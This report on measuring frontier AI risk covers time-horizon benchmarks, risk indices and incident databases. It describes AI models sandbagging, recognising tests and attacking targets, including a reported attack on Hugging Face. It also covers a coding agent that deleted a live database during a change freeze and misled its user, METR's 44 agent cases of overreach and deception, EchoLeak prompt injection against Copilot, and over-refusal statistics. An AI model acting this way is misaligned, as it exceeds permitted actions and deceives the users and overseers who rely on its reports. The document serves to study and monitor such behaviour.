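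The doubling time also has a weakness, because it treats every doubling as an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models covered most of this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those years came from the scale.

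### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an MIT Technology Review article. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, so it needed longer ones to tell the strongest models apart.

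Calibrating long tasks takes a lot of specialists' time. For 50 tasks of 32 hours each, having two people complete every task would take 3,200 hours. METR has often had to estimate completion times instead of measuring them. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. From tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, it later calculated that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The scale is therefore least precise for the longest tasks, the range where the newest models score.

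Some important abilities also can't be checked automatically, so the update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are good tests of what automatically graded tasks miss, but they need expert graders, whose standards may drift.

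How well the clean tasks represent real work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores from a different capability index into horizons. But METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and results that an algorithm can't score. A monitor can use the horizon to track capability on well-specified tasks without treating it as the amount of work a company can safely hand over to AI.

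### How a series of results breaks down

If test items leak into training data, models score well because they were trained on the answers. The usual sign is better performance on published items than on private ones, though such a gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof of leakage. METR checked for this in March 2026, when about 15% of its tasks were public. Leaving those out cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. But the model's gains over its predecessor on the public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning problems of a type it was good at in general. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that a few tasks had a large influence on the result.

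Private test questions reduce the danger but make outside checks harder. They can also leak during testing, since the model's host receives every question. METR requires hosts of open-weight models to retain none of the data.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Wide error bars are often the first sign. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, noted that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The long-term remedy is to build harder tests, though these may also saturate quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models solved it in the first round of testing. Until harder tests are ready, time and cost can still separate models with perfect scores. Constantin reports that two models with the same success rate differed in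 both, with the median successful attack taking GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers can detect it when someone else gets a much better result from the same model, or when the logs show many failures with trivial causes. On a public software benchmark in late 2024, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the leading model using a minimal scaffold. New models with a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agents, so testing only that way would have underestimated capabilities by about a generation. Besides METR's development set, a simple precaution is to increase the computing budget on a sample of tasks until the scores stop rising.

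A developer can update a model or its filters without changing the model's public name, so that an old score describes a version users can no longer reach. A monitor can detect such changes by rerunning a small, fixed set of test items every month on both the commercial model and an open-weight model whose files it has stored. If only the commercial model's results shift, the product has probably changed; if both shift, the fault is more likely in the testing setup. The monitor should run the stored model itself or choose its host carefully, because METR has found that it has to look for providers that run open-weight models stably and correctly.

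### Joining old and new tests

Every long-running test series eventually needs new tasks, and any difference between old and new scores then reflects changes in both the models and the test. Monitors can separate the two effects by running some of the same models on the old and new tasks.

For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also replaced its testing software. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, and three models on the new tasks with both. On the new tasks, the software made very little difference. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other. Most of the shift in time horizons therefore came from the changes to the tasks and from random variation between runs.

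The overlap also showed that multiplying all the old results by one number would have made some models look better than they were and others worse. With the new set-up, the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The overlap therefore has to include weak, middling and strong models. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and, for its long-run trend, kept the old figures for the earliest ones.

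From 2019 onwards, the joined series doubled every 196 days, the same as before the change. For models since 2023, the change shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. A careful monitor would publish both trends for the period they share and mark the join on the chart.

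Old models have to be tested on the new tasks while they are still available. METR could not rerun some of its models because developers had withdrawn them, and it tested two others on the new tasks shortly before they became unavailable. Small changes to a benchmark also need to be recorded. Gray Swan gives a revised benchmark a new version number and keeps a dated list of changes, so readers can check whether two scores came from the same test.

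### Why the conditions belong next to the score

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives good reasons to take the test seriously, since the network had its own threat model and a security review of its design. But three conditions limit what the result means, and it does not show that the model could break into every well-run company.

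The cyber safeguards were off, so the score can't be used to estimate how often a criminal with the public version would succeed. There were also no defenders to shut the model out, even if its activity was easy to detect. A setup error gave the model extra access at the start, so we can't tell from the 12 successes how often it would have got that far without that access.

These conditions affect the comparison between models less. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off and failed every attempt, so if it had the same extra access, its successors really are much stronger. To find out how much the error contributed, AISI could correct it, give the repaired range a new version number, and rerun at least one of the three models. Further runs with active defenders would test the step in the ransomware threat model where evidence is most needed.

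News coverage led with a time of just over five hours, but that was the fastest run, and the median was three times as long. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but that count doesn't show how many runs did not finish or why. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model, so the public version may differ in small ways. All three models came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI leads the field. AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

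### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a smaller problem for capability results than for propensity results, because a model that knows Zero Energy is a simulation still has to find a way in. The main worry with capability results is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. In tests up to October 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but saw no evidence that they tried it unprompted.

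METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The same review caught many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about anything that might make the results misleading, and the answers increased its confidence. An outside monitor would need to see the full reasoning to repeat the review, and would need the developer's cooperation to use the checklist.

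With propensity, it is uncertain even whether the measured rate is too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks took place entirely in simulation. If the model suspected this, it may have treated the attack as part of an exercise, and the 29.2% rate would be too high for ordinary use. But a model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual, which would make the rate too low. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which is a reason not to dismiss such results as play-acting, although the incident doesn't show how often they would do so.

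Evaluation awareness can also create a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it does not suspect a test and 1% of those in which it does. If it suspects a test in a fifth of its runs, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8.2%. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test in four-fifths of its runs, testers will measure 2.8%. The published results would show misbehaviour falling by about two-thirds, although the models differ only in how often they suspect a test.

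For this reason a monitor should publish the share of runs in which the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, and give the misbehaviour rate separately for runs with and without such a mention. Separating the runs corrects only roughly for the effect of suspicion, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and because suspicion may be more common in the least realistic scenarios, which could differ in other ways. More realistic scenarios help, especially ones that testers build from records of ordinary work. If a model's measured misbehaviour falls while these mentions become more common, the monitor shouldn't report an improvement until evidence from real use supports it.

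## Combining test results into a published risk index

A monitor that carefully tests every new model soon has hundreds of scores, more than most readers will read. Gray Swan publishes each result separately and leaves readers to combine them. Other monitors publish a risk index, which combines several test results into a single number using a stated rule. MacKenzie (2015) writes in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* that people in many fields use such indices to inform the public, follow a risk over time, compare it with other risks and support decisions. The choice of rule matters because two reasonable rules can rank the same models in opposite orders.

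### Concordia AI's platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The report covered 15 developers and gave separate results for each of the platform's four risk domains. A Capability Score summarises how well a model does on tests of dangerous skills. A Safety Score summarises how well it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its safeguards, or stays honest. The Risk Index combines the two scores, so it is highest for a capable model with poor safeguards.

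Concordia draws on existing benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
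| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways of getting around safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

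The two biology refusal tests give quite different results. On SciKnowEval, 35% of models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, while on SOSBench-Bio the same share refused fewer than a fifth. A model's biological Safety Score therefore depends heavily on how the two tests are weighted, and readers cannot tell from the scores which test's requests are closer to what a real attacker would ask.

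Over the year before the report, the record Risk Index, the highest that any model had reached so far, rose 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. One model with a high index is enough to raise the record, so these increases do not mean that every developer's models became riskier. The GPT and Claude families had low indices in all four domains throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had their highest indices early on and then improved in the three misuse domains. The sharp increases were in Grok's loss-of-control index and in the biological index of Hunyuan, Tencent's model family.

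For misuse, the riskiest model is arguably the one to watch, since attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes this argument and ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. A cost in dollars also has a plain meaning, which an index lacks. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because nobody seeks out a badly behaved model. In that case, a popular model with a middling index could matter more than a rarely used one with the worst index.

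The percentages can't be compared between domains either. Each index has its own tests and starting level, so the figures of 50% and 17% don't mean that loss-of-control risk grew three times as fast as chemical risk, or that any harm became 50% more likely.

Concordia also publishes a Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Most models in the set were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

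### How the choice of rule can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, both out of 100, and model B scores 40 and 50. A model's unsafe share is how far its safety score falls short of 100, which is 10% for A and 50% for B.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability × unsafe share | 8 | 20 | B |
| Average of capability and unsafe share | 45 | 45 | Neither |
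| The same average, counting capability twice | 56.7 | 43.3 | A |
| Capability × chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts | 52.1 | 40.0 | A |

The test results are the same in every row. The models tie when the weights are equal, so any extra weight on capability puts A first.

For misuse, multiplying the scores for capability and cooperation is easier to defend than averaging them, because an attacker needs a model that has the skill and will also cooperate. An average gives odd results at the extremes. If capability counts twice, a model that has no capability but never refuses gets an index of 33.3, although it is useless to an attacker.

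Multiplication also has a weakness, because it doesn't account for repeated attempts. Suppose that a safety score of 90 means the model's safeguards fail in 10% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Someone who tries ten times then has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once with model A, and is almost certain to succeed with model B. Since A is twice as capable, it becomes the more dangerous of the two from the seventh attempt onward.

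One way to allow for persistent attackers is to discount the safety score:

R = C × (1 − b × S/100)

Here R is the risk index, C is capability and S is safety. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the share of the measured safety that the monitor expects to survive a determined attack. With b at 1, the formula gives the table's scores of 8 for A and 20 for B. With b at 0.5, it gives 44 for A and 30 for B. The ranking switches when b is about 0.77. The value of b depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so it has to come from a threat model, not an ordinary refusal test. It should be low for open-weight models, since anyone with the model's files can retrain it to stop refusing.

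The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a real case close to this example: SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On cyber and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. If the index multiplied capability by the unsafe share, GLM-5.2's index would equal its full capability score, well above the index of a somewhat stronger model that usually refuses.

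A monitor also needs a rule for missing scores. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Scoring the unfinished tasks as failures would make the model look unskilled, and leaving it out would remove one of the best-safeguarded models from the comparison. It is better to leave the capability score blank, say why, and ask the developer for a version without safeguards.

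Concordia's Pareto set avoids having to choose a rule. Models A and B would both belong to it, because A is more capable and B is less safe. A third model with a capability of 30 and a safety score of 70 would not, because B is both more capable and less safe. Any rule that raises the index with capability and lowers it with safety would give this third model a lower index than B. However, the set doesn't rank its members, and it can become long when many models have similar scores.

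### The 2026 reports and the change to version 2.0

On 29 May, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced the report for the first quarter of 2026. According to its headline, misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. A single index averaging all four domains would have hidden this difference by showing modest overall progress. Even within one domain, a flat Risk Index can mean either that nothing has changed or that better safeguards have offset greater capability, so readers need the Capability and Safety Scores to tell which.

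Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July. Its August headline reported a severalfold rise, which suggests a far bigger change than the 17–50% in the first report. But the headline doesn't identify the "key threshold", the domains or the period, or separate the effect of newer models from that of any change in method.

The test scores give some reason to think that a change in method contributed to the jump, at least in cyber offence. The top score on the vulnerability test was already 91.7 in 2025, so it could have risen by at most 9%. On WMDP-Cyber the top score could have risen by at most 14%, and on CyBench to at most 2.5 times its level. Falling safety scores could have produced a severalfold rise in the index, since under simple multiplication a drop in safety from 90 to 60 quadruples it. However, according to the May headline,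 safeguards against misuse were improving. New tests or a new scale would explain the jump more easily.

The rise could still be real. Suppose an older model scores 80 on an easy test and 10 on a harder one, while a newer model scores 95 and 60. The score rises 19% on the easy test and sixfold on the harder one. Both figures are correct, and the harder test may be the better guide if it contains the tasks that matter to attackers. A large real jump in 2026 is also plausible, given how OpenAI's newest models did on Zero Energy. To separate real gains from the effect of changing the tests, Concordia would have to score the same older models under both versions, as METR did when it revised its time-horizon tasks. Until then, readers should treat version 2.0 as the start of a new series.

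*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' published capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. For cyber and biological misuse, it proposes deriving common thresholds from expected harm, using an explicit risk model that accounts for how a developer releases the AI model. A risk index's threshold could also be based on expected harm, but only if the monitor has worked out what becomes possible in the world at that index value. Otherwise, crossing the threshold means only that a model's score has passed a number the monitor picked.

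### Plain averages and a common scale

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, uses a simpler rule. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, the Risk Index on its dashboard averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

- how useful the model is for answering virology questions that could also help an attacker
- how easily attackers can get around its safeguards
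- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- how easily pressure makes it give answers it knows to be false
- how much it deceives and exploits others in text-based scenarios
- how often it takes intentionally harmful actions in text-based adventure games

When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Risk Index score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although it led the dashboard's separate capability rankings for both text and vision.

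Equal weighting is itself a choice about how much each test matters. If a developer cuts a model's overconfidence score by 30 points, the Risk Index improves by five points, the same as for a 30-point cut in the virology score. Few people worried about engineered pandemics would treat those two changes as equal. The index also mostly measures how a model behaves. None of the six tests measures hacking skill, so a weak model that lies under pressure could score worse than a well-behaved one capable of breaking into a hardened network. That may be acceptable in a measure of propensity, but the name "Risk Index" suggests something wider. Concordia's structure is better for misuse because it considers skill and safeguards together and keeps the domains separate.

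An overall ranking can hide how models differ on individual risks. *DeepSight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing the safety of language models, evaluated 14 models on nine dimensions of frontier risk. The overall scores spanned only about 13 percentage points, but eight different models came first on at least one dimension, and none came first on more than two. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a model for a particular purpose could easily pick one that did badly on the risk that mattered most.

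Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built its Capabilities Index to solve a different problem. Benchmarks vary in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average can reward a model for having taken the easy ones. Epoch's method estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, from all the available scores. It assumes that a model's expected score follows a curve:

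p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score as a share of full marks, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The method finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the whole table of scores.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and a is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 2 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 4 would score 98% and 50%. If the weaker model has taken only the easy benchmark and the stronger model only the hard one, a plain average puts the weaker model ahead, by 88% to 50%. Epoch's method ranks them correctly, provided that enough other models have taken both benchmarks to show how much their difficulty differs.

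This also lets a series continue after its original tests saturate, because new benchmarks can be added to the same scale. However, someone still has to choose the benchmarks, and the method assumes that a single underlying ability explains most of the differences between models. That assumption is reasonable for general capability, since models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming too. It would probably work badly for safety, where *DeepSight* found that strength on one dimension did not carry over to others. A monitor could use Epoch's approach for the capability half of a risk index and still report each safety test separately.

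### Whether policymakers need a single number

MacKenzie recommends building an index in three stages. The analyst describes the risk as a probability distribution, reduces the distribution to a numerical measure, and then translates the measure into an index. For AI-assisted fraud, this would mean estimating how likely losses of various sizes are, calculating the expected annual loss, and assigning it a level from 1 to 5. A reader could then trace a level 4 back to a sum of money. The AI indices described here are based on test scores rather than a probability distribution, so an index of 40 doesn't correspond to any number of victims or probability of an attack.

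European air traffic control has a better-grounded index, because it starts from real events. ANS Performance's *CRI* defines this Composite Risk Index as a total of all the safety incidents that people have reported, assessed and classified by severity. The index also involves judgement, because the calculation considers which risks people perceive as equivalent. A preliminary concept was published in 2019 and then refined to allow for local operating conditions. EUROCONTROL's *Technical note on Composite Risk Index Methodology* sets out the method. AI incident records are still too patchy to support a similar index.

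Another option is to publish probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* has several frontier models do their own research every week and estimate the chances of various catastrophes, including how those chances would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected. A probability has a clear meaning, and over time people can check whether forecasts came true, but there are hardly any past AI catastrophes to check these against. Each forecast comes with a short rationale, but readers can't recalculate the forecast as they could an index with published weights.

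Critics of indices object that the weights hide value judgements behind a precise-looking number. Anyone who combines hacking skill and dishonesty in one index, for example, must decide how many points of one are as bad as ten points of the other, and statistics can't settle that. Defenders reply that ministers and their staff won't read a hundred charts, and that if monitors don't provide a summary, somebody with less expertise or an interest in the outcome will.

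Policymakers do need a summary, as the defenders say, but it can have more than one number per model. Four domain indices, each shown with its capability and safety scores, fit on half a page. A narrow index is also easier to interpret, because a change in it points to a particular kind of danger. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, for instance, covers only specialised systems such as those that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate. An index is best used to show where something has changed and needs a closer look. It is a poor basis for a legal requirement or for declaring one model safer than another, particularly when their ranking depends on how the scores are weighted.

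A monitor that publishes an index should publish several other things beside it:

- the exact formula, with a reason for each weight
- every component score, the benchmark versions, and the rule for missing results
- the highest and lowest rank that each model gets under other reasonable weights
- how often the model refuses harmless requests
- scores for some of the same models under both the old and the new method whenever the method changes
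- what each threshold is supposed to mean in the world

The range of ranks is easy to calculate and probably does the most to prevent misreading. In the invented example, each model could rank first or second, so a reader can see at once that the tests don't establish which is riskier.

Refusals of harmless requests belong on the list because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score on most misuse tests. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* reports these refusals next to a risk score, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Among an older generation of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14.09 but the highest over-refusal score, 21.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66.29 and an over-refusal score of 1.4. OpenAI's o1, with 21.69 and 5.2, was nearly as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main difference was that o1 refused far fewer harmless requests, which an index based on the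 risk score alone would have missed.

Stelling and colleagues set a good example of how to explain scores. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores in their study of company frameworks, so a reader who disagrees with a score or a weight can change it and recalculate the total.

Established indices sometimes get a formal check as well. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) examined one for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*. Governments and aid organisations use that index to compare countries' risk of humanitarian crises. An auditor of an AI risk index could start by varying the weights and removing one benchmark at a time, recording which conclusions still hold. If the monitor has published its component scores, the auditor wouldn't need access to the models.

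## Collecting real-world incidents and interpreting the counts

A monitor can rerun a benchmark at any time, but it usually learns of real incidents from other people's accounts, often months later. There was also no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). A monitor's count therefore depends heavily on which sources it searches and which rules it uses to decide what qualifies.

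### Where the reports come from

News articles make up most of the public record, and they favour sudden, dramatic events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. When a chatbot gives an American user a shocking answer and it goes viral, the incident is very likely to end up in a database. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't, because no single victim has the means to pursue it and no journalist hears of it.

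Developers publish some cases that outsiders could not have seen. In a November 2025 misuse report, a developer disclosed the intrusion in which an attacker automated most of the work. Developers' system cards also describe problems that arose while staff were testing or using a model. The company chooses what to disclose in both kinds of document.

Security researchers report flaws before anyone exploits them, and other researchers examine records of ordinary use. Court cases can reveal documents that neither side would have published, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations and may come years after the event.

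Mandatory filings are the least selective source of incident data. California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its total mileage every year. Few other AI systems are subject to such a requirement, and the newer AI laws mostly require reports to regulators without requiring anyone to publish them.

### Three databases, two of them with their own intake

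Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors review them. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is almost entirely automatic. It uses language models to pick out relevant events from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker gets its incidents from the AIID. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it takes about 1,600 of them and uses a language model to classify them.

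| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | An incident if harm occurred, a hazard if it plausibly could have | Whatever the AIID includes |
| Intake | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Automatic news feed | None of its own |
| Classification | Human editors | Language models | Language models, using five classification schemes |
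| Duplicates | Editors attach later reports to the existing incident | Software groups similar events, but often splits late articles off | Inherits the AIID's decisions |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents by about May | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by about May | About 1,600 incidents |

If the MIT tracker and the AIID both show a rise, that counts as only one piece of evidence, because they contain the same incidents. The OECD monitor is a better check, but it probably draws on many of the same news stories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes a sharp increase in both the AIID and the OECD monitor, but a surge of press interest in AI could raise both counts.

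The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classifies a near miss as "near harm" only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. By the same rule, the database would normally exclude an attack that a model's own filter blocked. A frontier monitor should record such attempts separately, because they show who is trying to do what and which safeguard stopped them.

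Duplicates can greatly change the totals. Suppose a family sues a chatbot company eight months after a death. The AIID's editors would attach the lawsuit to the existing incident, but the OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

When Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entry counts in the AIID also overstate the number of cases, but by less. Of its 12 matching entries for 2025, only six were about individual people, and the rest were safety tests or composite stories. Its editors may also create one entry for a whole campaign and separate entries for events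 within it.

### Handling one incident

The coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes is a useful case to work through.

The monitor first has to establish what happened. The AIID's editors deliberately set a modest standard. They want at least one source that clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm, but they record allegations without ruling on them, using words such as "reportedly". That is sensible for an archive, but a monitor that wants to use the case as evidence about a model should check each claim separately. Backups could confirm the deletion and the agent's creation of fake user records, while the chat transcript would show what the agent told its user about restoring the data.

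Atherton and McGregor also suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Here the answer is no, so the agent is implicated. But someone had given it the power to change a live database, so it may not be the only cause.

Next, the monitor gathers every report of the event into one record. Reports often disagree on details. After a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in New Jersey, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were in hospital. An editor who relied on the headlines could have recorded this one incident as two.

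Software can help match new reports to existing incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 815 AIID incidents and 3,805 reports. The best method compared the meaning of a new report's title and text with that of existing incidents, and its top three suggestions included the right incident 98% of the time. With titles alone, the figure was 77%. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the result doesn't show how well the software would recognise a new event. An editor still has to decide when none of the suggestions fits.

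The next step is to classify the harm, which people find hard to agree on. The MIT tracker scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

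Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five of the tracker's schemes, but only after the team had rewritten one of the prompts using those same ten incidents. The comparison probably also favoured the models, because they were scored against the answers the reviewers settled on after discussion, while the human figure compares the reviewers' first answers with each other. Language models seem good enough for sorting incidents into broad groups. A monitor should have two people score each severe case independently and publish both scores if they differ.

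The monitor then needs to find out which model was involved. News stories usually name a product, and one product may run several models over a year. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every report include the exact version of the model and the system around it. Without the version, nobody can look up how that model did on the relevant tests.

Ezell and colleagues also provide a method for finding causes, which they adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They look for three types. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information it had. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. Applied to the deleted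 database, the method produces hypotheses like these:

| Type of cause | Hypothesis | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The surrounding software allowed destructive commands without approval | Technical documentation and change logs |
| Contextual factor | The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had full access | The prompts and the database permissions |
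| Cognitive error | The agent missed the freeze, or registered it and deleted the data anyway | The agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions |

The two versions of the cognitive error call for different responses. A more prominent warning might have worked if the agent missed the instruction, but if it registered the instruction and went ahead, the case is much stronger evidence about loss of control. The agent's written reasoning may show which happened, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

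Public sources rarely contain this evidence. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract a user's confidential data. Researchers found the flaw, and both it and Microsoft's fix are public, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had misidentified the attacker's text as a legitimate request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway.

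Evidence can also be lost over time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a policy violation. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. A monitor that waits for more details may find the logs deleted, so it should ask the developer to preserve them on the day it hears of a serious incident.

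The last step is to record what remains unknown. The AIID's guide discourages routine "unknown" tags and has editors describe uncertainty in a free-text note. Fixed fields are better for a monitor, with entries such as "model version: not disclosed" or "agent's reasoning: not available". The monitor can then count how often a missing fact prevented a conclusion and tell developers which facts it most needs.

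### METR's collection of agent incidents

The harm an agent causes is a poor guide to how worrying its behaviour was. An agent may cause great damage through a simple mistake, or go far beyond its instructions in a test where nobody gets hurt. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* therefore grades behaviour rather than harm. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Many happened during testing and harmed nobody, so they would not count as incidents under the OECD's definition.

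Each case gets a score on two scales defined in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended. Deceptiveness is how much it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. An agent that openly uses an account without permission would score higher on overreach, while one that stays within its task but lies about having finished would score higher on deceptiveness.

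Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task, and in the highest, it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. Because the tiers are tied to oversight, a company can use a score to see which of its precautions would have been enough.

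Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But METR would be less likely to learn of a case in which an agent successfully hid the evidence, and it says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

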